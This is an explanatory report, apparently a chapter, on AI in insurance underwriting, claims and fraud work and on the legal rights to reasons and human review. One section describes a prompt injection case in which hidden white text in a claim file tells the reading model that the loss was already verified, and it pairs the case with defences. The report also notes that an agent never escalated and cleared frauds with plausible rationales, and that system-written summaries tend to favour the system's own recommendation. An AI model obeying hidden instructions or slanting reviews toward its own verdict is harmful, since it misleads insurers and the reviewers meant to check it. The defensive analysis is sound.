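### Giving reasons without inviting false answers

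Explaining a decision can help people game it, as firms sometimes argue, but the risk is often smaller than it seems because a lender can give the true reason for a refusal without publishing its whole formula. (The section on notice, reasons and human review covers what the law requires.) An applicant who is told that her income was too low might look for better-paid work, or she might overstate her income next time. The lender can prevent the overstatement by checking her income against payroll records, which will also confirm the increase if she does find a better job. Withholding the reason wouldn't prevent it, because anyone can guess that income matters.

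## Using language models and agents for commercial submissions, claims intake and alert investigation

Commercial insurers often lack the kind of form that lets a lender check an applicant's income against payroll records, one that asks everyone the same questions and stores each answer in the same place. A broker who wants cover for a client's warehouses may send an email, a spreadsheet of the buildings and their values, and a scanned history of past losses. Insurers call this package a submission, and every broker lays it out differently.

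Older software looked for each fact in a fixed place, so a template built for one broker's spreadsheet failed on another's. S&P Global's *At ITC London 2026, AI makes insurance innovation a must‑have* (2026) reports that some submissions still arrive as messy PDFs, long email chains and handwritten notes, which skilled staff have to sort by hand. Language models can find a building's value in a layout they have never processed before, which removes much of this obstacle. However, they may enter a wrong value where a template that found none would usually leave the field blank.

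### From a broker's email to a quote

Suppose a broker asks an insurer to cover 12 warehouses. (Examples in this section without a cited source are invented.) The software can do the following before an underwriter opens the file:

- Extract: copy each building's address, age, value and sprinkler system, and the client's past losses, into fixed fields.
- Check for gaps: find that the loss history stops in 2023 and draft an email asking for the rest.
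- Compare with appetite: check whether the warehouses are the kind of risk the insurer wants, for example not built of wood.
- Rank: put the submissions that fit best at the top of the underwriter's list.
- Draft: write a summary of the risk.

AIG Assist, a tool at the large US insurer AIG, works much like this. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG*, underwriters can now start with the submissions that fit AIG's criteria instead of taking them in the order they arrive.

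The underwriter still decides whether to offer cover, on what terms and at what price, and whether to bind it, which commits the insurer to the contract. But the ranking can determine which submissions get a quote. If she has time for only 40 submissions out of 100, the 60 ranked lowest get none, although neither she nor the software has refused them.

An insurer can also decide in advance which risks to accept. AIG and the broker McGill and Partners have announced that AIG analysed McGill's portfolio and wrote criteria for underwriting in real time on McGill's platform. AIG expects to take 25% of up to $1.6 billion in premiums. Several insurers share each risk in this market, so an underwriter at another company may well have examined it. For AIG's share, the main human decision is which criteria to use, much as a lender's is which thresholds to set.

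### What AIG has measured

In 2025, AIG's executives gave investors early results for one group of policies sold to private companies and non-profits. They said the time to underwrite a submission had fallen from three or four weeks to less than a day and the share of submissions that AIG bound had risen from 15% to 20%, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG* (2025).

Lexington, the AIG unit that covers risks ordinary insurers often turn down, received 300,000 submissions in 2024 and bound about 2% of them. AIG hopes to receive 500,000 submissions and bind 6% of them by 2030. Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG’s GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes ‘Beyond Expectations’* (2026) reports that Lexington has passed 370,000 submissions, after a 26% rise in a year. This growth reflects how much brokers send rather than how well AIG handles it, and submissions had already grown tenfold between 2018 and 2024.

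The most specific results are for Lexington's property insurance for mid-sized companies, where AIG claims the tool helped underwriters quote 30% more submissions, cut the time to quote by 55% and increased binding by about 40% (Musselwhite, 2026, *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*).

These are AIG's own figures, and they measure speed and volume. Binding more business is good only if the premiums cover the losses, and an insurer could also bind more by underpricing every warehouse by 10%. To show that its decisions had improved, AIG would have to compare losses on similar policies that underwriters selected with and without the tool, which can take years. Market changes would complicate the comparison. *New AIG CEO Anderson Talks Marketplace 'Pass-Throughs,' Opportunity* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that by August 2026 competition was pushing down property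 rates and AIG was deliberately shrinking Lexington's property business in some areas.

As of May 2026, AIG was also beta testing a system of several agents, which are language models that can use other software and choose their next step. One agent might extract the data, another compare the risk with AIG's guidelines, a third check the price and a fourth combine their work. AIG said human oversight would remain essential. Agreement between such agents may be weak evidence that a decision is right, because if the first one misreads a warehouse's age, the others will rely on the wrong age and may all approve the risk.

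### Food and pet claims at Allianz

In July 2025, the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims below A$500 for food spoiled in power cuts, which many households file at once after a storm. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the project's seven agents. A planner starts the work and a "cyber" agent oversees data security. Others check the policy, check the weather, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then summarises the results for a claims handler, less than five minutes after the customer files the claim. The weather check is especially useful because it tests the claim against a fact that the customer did not supply.

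Allianz says Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%. The time before Nemo was four days or more in one Allianz account and around seven days in another, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In April, Allianz Australia (2026) still described the tool as piloted in Australia, with the “potential” to reduce average times by around 80%. None of these accounts gives an error rate, although Allianz says it compares the software's outputs with actual claim outcomes.

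The descriptions of the handler's role also differ. According to the first account, Allianz never automates payout decisions, while according to the later one, the system escalates potential rejections to experienced handlers. Both can be true, but Nemo's straight-through rate depends on which claims the handlers see. The rate is zero if a handler confirms every payment, whereas if handlers saw only the potential rejections, Nemo would be an approve-only system that paid most claims straight through.

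Allianz has moved past the pilot stage in automating German pet insurance claims. Software reads the vet's invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number, and sends uncertain cases to staff. Allianz says it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. This straight-through rate is far above the 7% for personal insurance in the 2023 survey, but pet claims are unusually small and simple.

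Less information is available about Allianz Partners, the group's assistance and travel insurance business. PYMNTS reports that the business used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes, while people still made the decisions. Allianz says the business also has a voice assistant that takes roadside calls in several languages and prioritizes urgent ones. Speed is a poor measure of that assistant because its worst mistake would be to treat an emergency as routine.

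### How many of Swiss Re's alerts were right

Swiss Re's corporate insurance unit receives more than 40,000 claims a year, and a single loss can produce thousands of documents. Since mid-2024 its ClaimsGenAI tool has searched them for signs of fraud and for cases in which someone else should pay. Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* reports over 1,000 alerts for “potential irregularities” in the first year. These irregularities may have innocent explanations, although PYMNTS describes the alerts as fraud alerts.

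Swiss Re says a “significant share” of these cases led to real savings but gives no number. If each of the 1,000 alerts cost $2,000 to investigate and 100 were right, each success would cost $20,000. That could still be worthwhile on a claim for several million dollars, but the same hit rate would lose money on small claims.

The tool also found hundreds of third-party recovery opportunities that handlers had not already discovered. This is better evidence because it shows what the software added to the handlers' work, but it doesn't show how many false leads they had to follow or how many recoveries both they and the software missed.

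### Extraction errors that look like clean cases

Suppose an insurer's software extracts 20 facts from each submission and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about 330 of every 1,000 submissions would contain at least one error. For 95% of submissions to be free of errors, the software would have to get each fact right about 99.7% of the time.

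AIG's executives also told investors that data quality had increased by more than 90%, though they may have meant that it rose to more than 90%. If each field were 90% accurate and errors were independent, only 12% of submissions with 20 fields would be free of error.

Errors are rarely independent, because one faint scan can spoil ten fields. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 submissions of 20 fields each contain 400 wrong fields. The share of submissions free of error could be anywhere from 60%, if each error falls in a different submission, to 98%, if the errors are concentrated in submissions where every field is wrong. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the share of whole submissions that its software gets right. Errors also differ in importance. If only five of the 20 fields affect the decision, and errors are independent, about 10% of submissions contain an error that matters.

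The most dangerous errors make a bad risk look good. Suppose the warehouses' two-page loss history lists a $900,000 fire on the second page. If the software reads only the first page and records total losses of zero, the submission passes every rule and rises to the top of the list. A blank field would have prompted a question to the broker, but a recorded zero does not. The opposite error, such as reading $9,000 as $900,000, sends a good risk to the bottom, where an underwriter may never open it. The insurer then has no later losses to reveal the mistake, so it needs to check a random sample from the bottom of the list.

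Several ordinary checks can catch such errors. The software should record "not found" separately from zero and show the page where it found each number. It can add up the yearly losses and compare the sum with the total on the document. A second program can also read the few fields that decide the outcome and refer any disagreement to a person, though both programs may misread the same smudged figure.

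Many systems refer a field to a person when the model's stated confidence is low. But a language model can output "95% sure" beside a wrong answer, so an insurer has to check that the figure is calibrated before using it to decide which fields to refer. It should check scans, handwriting and spreadsheets separately, because good results on neat spreadsheets can make the overall result look acceptable even when results on handwriting are poor.

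### An agent that investigates fraud cases

Fraud analysts also spend much of their time collecting facts from different sources. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested whether an agent could do this for cases that were hard for an ordinary fraud classifier. The data came from PaySim, a simulation with 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, 0.13% of them fraudulent.

Sharma first had to remove a clue that made the simulated frauds easy to detect. The change in the sender's balance matched the transaction amount almost exactly in 99% of the frauds, compared with 21% of legitimate transactions. Removing this clue lowered the classifier's average precision from 0.998 to 0.768, where 1 means that every fraud ranks above every legitimate transaction. A bank considering a tool that its vendor tested on simulated data should ask whether anyone looked for such clues.

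Adding information about links between accounts, such as how many people had paid the recipient, did not improve the overall score. It did help when Sharma planted rings of five accounts that passed stolen money along. The classifier with this information caught all 39 of the planted transactions in the test data, and the one without it caught 30. Because other transactions from the same rings were in the training data, this shows only that the links help find more transactions from a known ring.

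The agent received 60 transactions with mid-range fraud scores, half of them fraudulent. It used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model much weaker than the best models of late 2026. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the linked accounts, and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale.

The agent was right in 39 cases. Treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right in 43. The two methods disagreed eight times, and each time the agent cleared a transaction that the threshold had marked as fraud. The agent was wrong in six of the eight, and gave a coherent rationale every time. In one case, it noted that nine people had sent money to the account, which could be suspicious, but cleared the payment because it resembled the closest legitimate example more than the closest fraudulent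 one.

Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two about 29% of the time, so the study doesn't prove that the agent was worse. It still gives good reason not to expect much improvement, because all the agent's tools drew on the same data and classifier and so gave it few new facts. The loan officers in Zhejiang added value when they learned something the software didn't have, and an agent is more likely to help if it can get new information, such as an invoice from the customer.

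The sample also makes the accuracy figures hard to apply to a bank. Half the agent's cases were fraudulent, compared with only about 0.18% of transactions with similar middling scores in the full test data. If the agent made mistakes at the same rates there, then of the transactions the classifier had flagged, it would correctly clear nearly 190 harmless ones for each fraud it wrongly cleared. That might be worthwhile for small payments but far too risky for large ones. The estimate rests on only two harmless transactions that the agent correctly cleared, so a bank would need to repeat the test with many more.

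### When the agent should hand a case to a person

The agent never chose "escalate", although it was wrong in 21 of the 60 cases. Sharma therefore tried a rule that did not rely on the agent's own judgement. It sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65, that is, if the agent had overruled a fairly confident score. The rule referred two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. The system accepted the agent's verdict in the other 58, and 39 of those were right.

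Sharma wrote the rule after inspecting these same cases, so it needs a test on new ones. Even on these cases, the rule did not make the agent worth using. If a person had decided both referrals correctly, the agent and the person together would have got 41 cases right, fewer than the 43 the classifier got right on its own.

Sharma's figures also do not support keeping the classifier's verdict and using the agent only to find cases for review. The classifier was wrong in two of the eight cases where the agent disagreed with it (25%) and in 15 of the 52 where the agent agreed (29%). Disagreement helped identify the agent's mistakes but not the classifier's, which are the ones a bank relying on the classifier needs to find.

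### Instructions hidden in documents

Someone who submits a document can include instructions for the model that reads it. For example, a claimant could add a line in white type on a white page stating that an adjuster has already verified the loss and that missing receipts don't matter. A person wouldn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the file and may follow it as if the insurer had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Agents that investigate alerts are also exposed, because the suspect may have written the payment references or company website that the agents read.

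An insurer can compare the text in a file with what is visible on the page and refer any mismatch to a person. It should also limit what the model can do if hidden text misdirects it. If the model that reads documents can only fill in fields, and ordinary code applies the coverage rules and the payment limit, hidden text cannot make the model issue a payment. Hidden text can still cause a false entry in a field, as a forged invoice can, but the insurer can catch both by checking with the garage or shop.

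### Reviewers who approve the summary

A good summary can make it affordable for a person to review every claim. If a full review of a A$250 claim for spoiled food costs A$40 and catches 60% of false claims, it is worth doing under the earlier formula only when the chance that the claim is false exceeds 27%. If the handler reads a summary instead and the review costs A$2, the threshold falls to 1.3%.

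This assumes she still catches 60%. A summary written by the system that assessed the claim will usually support that system's recommendation, and may leave out the detail that would have made her doubt it. If she approves whatever the system recommends, the A$2 spent on her review is wasted.

An insurer can test how well a reviewer catches errors by planting false claims, as a bank can with alerts, and attaching a fluent summary to each that recommends payment. If the reviewer stops 10 out of 50, her catch rate is 20%, and the threshold for a review costing A$2 rises to 4%. The insurer can then try showing her the receipts and policy first and having her enter the amount and date of the loss before she sees the recommendation. This takes longer, so the insurer should repeat the test to see whether she catches enough extra errors to cover the cost of the added time.

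## Giving people notice, reasons and human review of automated decisions

A handler who approves whatever a summary recommends can also create a legal problem for her employer, because in Europe a customer's rights over a decision depend partly on whether a person was really involved in it.

Suppose a lender's software rejects a woman's application for a $12,000 loan, and an insurer's software rejects a driver's $1,400 claim because its records show that his policy had lapsed. (Uncited examples in this section are invented.) The table shows the main things the woman and the driver can each demand.

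| Place | Refused loan | Refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU | From the lender: notice of the refusal without delay, an explanation and a review by a person | From the insurer, if software alone decided: an explanation, normally within a month of asking, and a review by a person |
| UK | From the lender, if no person was meaningfully involved: information about the decision and a review by a person | From the insurer: the same, and an answer to any complaint within eight weeks, after which he can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service |
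| US | From the lender: notice within 30 days of a completed application, with the main reasons or an offer to supply them | From the insurer: an explanation of the denial, by a deadline that depends on the state |

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A firm can make such a decision only if:

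- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the customer's rights; or
- the customer has given explicit consent.

In each case the customer must be able to have a person step in, give her side and contest the decision.

The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. An automatic approval also has legal effects because it creates a contract, so a lender should have an exception that covers both refusals and approvals.

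Health data is subject to a stricter rule. If the driver also claims for a sore neck, the insurer can't rely on the contract exception alone to let software decide the claim using his medical records. It also needs his explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

### When the score is the decision

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and making the final decision itself. The CJEU considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights. It said that its clients made the decisions.

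The CJEU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender “draws strongly” on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

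A bureau in SCHUFA's position therefore needs its own exception. The contract exception fits awkwardly because the applicant wants a contract with the lender, so national law matters. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) summarises Germany's new rules on scoring. Scores may not use a person's age, sex, name, address or the payments in and out of their bank account, and the person can ask which criteria the score used and how heavily each counted. The article advises lenders to check how far these limits also cover scorecards they build themselves.

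### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It also told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which didn't explain the refusal.

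The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she couldn't easily understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

For example, the lender could tell the woman in the table that it estimated her risk of default at 18% and refuses applicants above 16.3%. It could add that if she had owed €2,000 less on her credit card, the estimate would have been 15% and an underwriter would have reviewed her application. If she had already repaid the €2,000, she would then know to contest the lender's record of her debt. The lender shouldn't promise that repaying €2,000 will get her a loan, because the underwriter might still refuse.

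Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected the rest of its method. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would put a trade secret at risk.

The case also shows that someone may wait years for an explanation if the company resists. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that ruling.

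### A wider right for borrowers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender can avoid it by giving an underwriter a real part in the decision. For many loans, the EU's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. An applicant therefore also has this right if she was referred to an underwriter because of her score and the underwriter refused her.

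A loan applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can give her own view. She can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it has to tell her about the automated processing, her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. Article 18 contains these rights but sets no deadline for the review. A lender should set its own, because a favourable answer after three months is of little use to someone who needed a car to start a job.

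An applicant who exercises the right to a review can still be refused a loan. The directive lets a lender provide credit only if the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so even a sympathetic reviewer needs evidence that the applicant can afford the loan.

The rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They cover loans of up to €100,000 and some "buy now, pay later" credit, but not mortgages, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). Borrowers use the rights through national laws:

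- Germany: a lender that refuses someone because of a credit bureau's information must also name the database and the categories of data it consulted, according to Mittelstand Cafe.
- Ireland: regulations implementing the directive took effect on the same day, as Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports.
- Austria: a new Consumer Credit Act took effect that day too, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026).
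- France: the government completed its implementing law in September 2025, according to Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*.
- Netherlands: a draft decree published in December 2025 included the rights to an explanation and a review, according to Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*.

The EU AI Act will add separate duties for credit-scoring systems (see the section on bank and insurance supervisors).

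The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Supporters in industry wanted the article to state clearly that a firm can automate a decision even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among EU governments had dropped the change.

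The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026. The summary in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) doesn't mention Article 22, but it is short and could have left out a small amendment. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, so for now lenders have to follow the existing article.

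### The UK's looser rule

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The firm must still give the customer information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

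Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In judging this, a firm has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. In AI guidance written under the old rules, the UK's data protection regulator says reviewers should play an active part, consider all the relevant information, and have the authority and competence to go against the software's recommendation. UK courts may take the two CJEU judgments into account but don't have to follow them.

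A refused customer may have more success by complaining to the lender or insurer. If the firm rejects her complaint, she normally has six months to take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can look at whether the firm treated her fairly, regardless of whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US federal law gives an applicant who is refused credit a right to reasons but no general right to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the lender must either state its main reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Telling her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

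The reasons given must be the ones that produced the refusal, but the lender can identify them in more than one way. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts comparing the applicant's points on each scorecard factor, such as card balances or income, with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who only just passed |
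|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Income | 15 | 20 | 24 |

When the lender compares the declined applicant with all applicants, she is furthest behind on card balances, by 20 points. When it compares her with those who only just passed, she is furthest behind on income, by nine points. The second comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows what separated her from people who got a loan. The lender should choose one method in advance so that it can't pick whichever reason is easier to defend.

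If an applicant passes the automated scoring but is referred to an underwriter who refuses her, the reasons given to her must come from the underwriter's assessment, so underwriters have to record their reasons.

In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex to explain, and can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't accurate. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its older guidance, so a lender should check the circulars' status before citing them. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

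If the lender based the refusal on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes with the agency, which usually has 30 days to investigate. This may help her more than the lender's reasons if a debt in her file belongs to someone else.

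These credit notices don't cover the driver's claim. Most states require insurers to explain promptly why they denied a claim, and he can complain to the state's insurance department. Federal rules give patients in most employer health plans a stronger right. Patients have at least 180 days to appeal, and the person who decides the appeal cannot be the one who denied the claim or that person's subordinate, and cannot defer to the first decision.

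Exemptions for financial data and financial firms limit what state privacy laws add. From January 2027, businesses already using automated decision software must follow California rules that cover lending and give people rights to notice, information and, in many cases, an opt-out. But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. Minnesota lets people question the result of profiling and learn what they could have done to get a different result, but its law also has broad exemptions for financial firms.

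### What makes a review real

If an underwriter reviews an application before the lender decides, the decision may fall outside Article 22. If software has already decided, the customer can ask a person to review the result. But if the reviewer signs whatever the software recommends, the first decision is still automated, and when a customer contests it, the result isn't really reconsidered.

The reviewer first needs authority to change the result. If the driver proves he paid his premium, she must be able to pay his claim, even if the insurer's database still lists the policy as lapsed. She doesn't have that authority if her screen only lets her confirm the denial or send the claim back to the software.

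The reviewer also needs information beyond the recommendation, including the records the software used and whatever the customer has sent. Under California's rules, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

A reviewer with 200 refusals to check in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That may be enough to compare two dates but not to read three months of bank statements. Cigna's reviewers allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which would be too little time to open a patient's file.

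Finally, the firm should record what the reviewer looked at, what new evidence she received, what she decided and why. If it keeps only the final result, it can't later show that she considered anything. Germany has banned lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications approved, according to Mittelstand Cafe. Pressure to approve was among the factors associated with worse decisions by the loan officers in Zhejiang.

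### Reviewers who almost always agree

Suppose a lender's reviewer checks 1,000 automatic refusals and changes only 10. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act sets a minimum number of changes, and 99% agreement may be correct if the software rarely makes mistakes. To check, the lender can have experienced underwriters re-examine a random 100 of the 990 refusals she upheld. If they find eight that she should have changed, she probably missed about 79 in total. Even if all 10 of her changes were right, she caught only about 11% of the wrongful refusals. If they find none, the lender has better evidence that she is doing her job, although there could still be up to about 30 mistakes among the 990.

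A high agreement rate could still count against the lender in court. In the SCHUFA case, it mattered that banks refused almost everyone with a poor score. But one company calculated that score and another used it, so the judgment didn't decide whether a lender that calculates its own score can rely on an underwriter who nearly always follows it. A customer could argue that such a decision is effectively automated, and the lender's best answer would be files showing what the underwriter checked. A lender shouldn't respond by giving underwriters a quota of overrides, because they could meet it by changing correct decisions.

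### How many people ask, and what it costs

The best figures on challenges to decisions are the Medicare Advantage ones given earlier. Patients appealed only about 12% of denials but won most of those appeals. These figures cover all appeals, not only those against automated decisions. Lenders' figures may be quite different, and Article 18 of the new credit directive doesn't require lenders to publish any.

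A firm can learn more from successful challenges by looking for their common causes. Suppose 30 applicants get refusals overturned because a lender's software misread payslips from one employer. If 5% of those affected asked for a review, the mistake affected about 600 people. The lender should reopen the other 570 cases without waiting for complaints.

Lenders object that reviews are expensive, and they are partly right. Using the same costs that set the referral band earlier, refusing an applicant with a 25% risk of default was cheaper than an ordinary review ($300 against $470). But $400 of the $470 comes from bad loans that the reviewer wrongly approves, and only $40 from her time. If the applicant supplies evidence that lets the reviewer catch 90% of bad loans instead of 60%, the average cost of a review falls to $170, which is less than the cost of refusing. The lender should therefore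 ask for the missing evidence at the start of the review, instead of having a second person read the same file.

Firms also worry that explanations will reveal their controls to fraudsters. The GDPR allows for some of this concern by letting EU or national law authorise automated decisions to monitor and prevent fraud, with safeguards for the customer. A lender can also give its reason for a refusal without publishing its formula, and an insurer can tell a claimant that his photograph appears to show the same damage as an earlier claim without describing how its software compares images.

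## Meeting the expectations of bank and insurance supervisors

A supervisor can ask a lender to justify the system that produced thousands of refusals, as well as the single refusal a customer might ask about. What the lender must show depends partly on whether the supervisor relies on a binding rule or on guidance, which a firm may depart from for a good reason. Enforcement cases indicate which failures regulators will punish.

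### Evidence to keep ready

US and European supervisors look for much of the same evidence. The table shows what this evidence would be for the invented lender described earlier, which automatically refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 16.3%.

| Evidence | What the lender could show |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Every score, rule and threshold that decides or refers applications, with a named owner for each |
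| Reason for each threshold | The calculation behind 16.3%, including the assumed costs and the underwriters' measured accuracy |
| Validation | A test, by someone who did not build the score, of whether applicants scored at 3% default about 3% of the time |
| Monitoring | Monthly figures on referrals, overrides and defaults, with a level for each that triggers an investigation |
| Vendor oversight | The lender's own test of any score it buys, using its own applicants |
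| Staffing | The number of referrals per underwriter and the age of the oldest case waiting |
| Records | Who changed each threshold, when, on what evidence and over whose objections |

A firm can easily neglect the reason for a threshold, because it can operate for years with a number that somebody chose in a meeting. After Bank of America's penalty, Legal 500 advised banks to support their thresholds with data, document them and revisit them as risks change. If this lender's new underwriters caught only 30% of bad loans instead of 60%, it should lower its refusal threshold to about 10% and record why.

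### US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC) issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions that rely on a model's output. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced the regulators' 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

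The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition covers a lender's default score but excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them, like one that refers every applicant whose date of birth doesn't match her credit file.

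This boundary could leave out some important systems. A points system like Bank of America's is arguably not a model if staff choose the points by judgement, because adding them up is simple arithmetic. A bank should therefore include its rules and point totals in its inventory, even though the guidance doesn't cover them.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank can use the guidance to test an ordinary statistical model that scores alerts, but it must work out its own controls for a language model that investigates them. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds.

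The amount of testing a model needs depends on how much of the business relies on it and what it is used for. The regulators generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet legal requirements. An alert score can therefore need thorough testing even though it earns the bank no money.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. The validator examines the design, assumptions and data, and compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes. For straight-through decisions, this comparison requires random samples like those described earlier. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete can limit its use or monitor it more closely. For example, it could use a new score to close only alerts about small sums until then.

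The people who test a model also need enough independence to criticise it and enough influence to get it changed. Bank of America had the expertise but didn't act on its own validation reports.

A bank still needs to do these checks on a model it buys. The vendor may refuse to disclose its code, but the bank can run the product on its own past alerts and compare the results with what its investigators found. It should also consider what its models have in common. If a fraud score and a default score use the same payroll data, one faulty feed can make a bad application get good results on both.

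The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but in a footnote they reserve the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They can therefore still penalise a bank that skips a validation if the untested model causes it to miss reports that the law requires.

### FinCEN's proposal on where to put resources

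Also in April, the US Treasury's FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN (2026) describes them as a move away from a “check-the-box” exercise. Banks and other financial firms would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. A bank could, for example, move five analysts from alerts about salary payments to alerts about money orders.

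The proposal separates designing a programme from carrying it out. If a bank had designed its programme properly, regulators could take major action over the programme only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. Before taking such action, a federal bank regulator would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice, according to Mondaq (2026). This limit on enforcement would not cover other violations, such as failing to file a SAR. The exception is large for a bank whose software closes alerts, because wrongly closing an alert can leave a SAR unfiled.

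A bank also would not be free to let its staffing fall behind its work. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) gives examples of material failure, including controls that staff don't perform consistently or on time because resources have become inadequate, and monitoring that misses material volumes or types of transactions. FinCEN expects firms to learn of such problems from sources including backlog reports. Moving analysts away from salary payments would be consistent with the proposal, but dismissing them while risky alerts waited for months would not.

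FinCEN also encourages banks to try machine learning and generative AI. It says responsible experiments would not increase a bank's risk of enforcement "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". The protection is narrow because a regulator could still act on cases the new software missed.

FinCEN shares some banks' concern that the older model-risk guidance was too burdensome and a poor fit for money-laundering systems. Some of the required paperwork may well have been useless, but Bank of America's validation reports are a reason to keep the testing. The proposal would also discourage auditors from replacing a bank's decisions about risk with their own. An auditor's objection to a bank's threshold would then be weak if it rested only on a preference for a lower one, but strong if the auditor had found that 40% of the cases just below the bank's threshold deserved a SAR.

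Comments closed on 9 June. The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators' matching proposal in April but issued its own in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these rules as proposals on 26 October. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed separate changes to how banks identify the owners of corporate customers, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). A bank should check whether the April proposal has become final before relying on the proposed limits on enforcement.

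### Large penalties alongside looser guidance

Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) counts five US enforcement actions in October 2026, with penalties totaling more than $2 billion. FinCEN and the OCC imposed Bank of America's $1.2 billion penalty. Both had proposed or issued more flexible rules in the spring.

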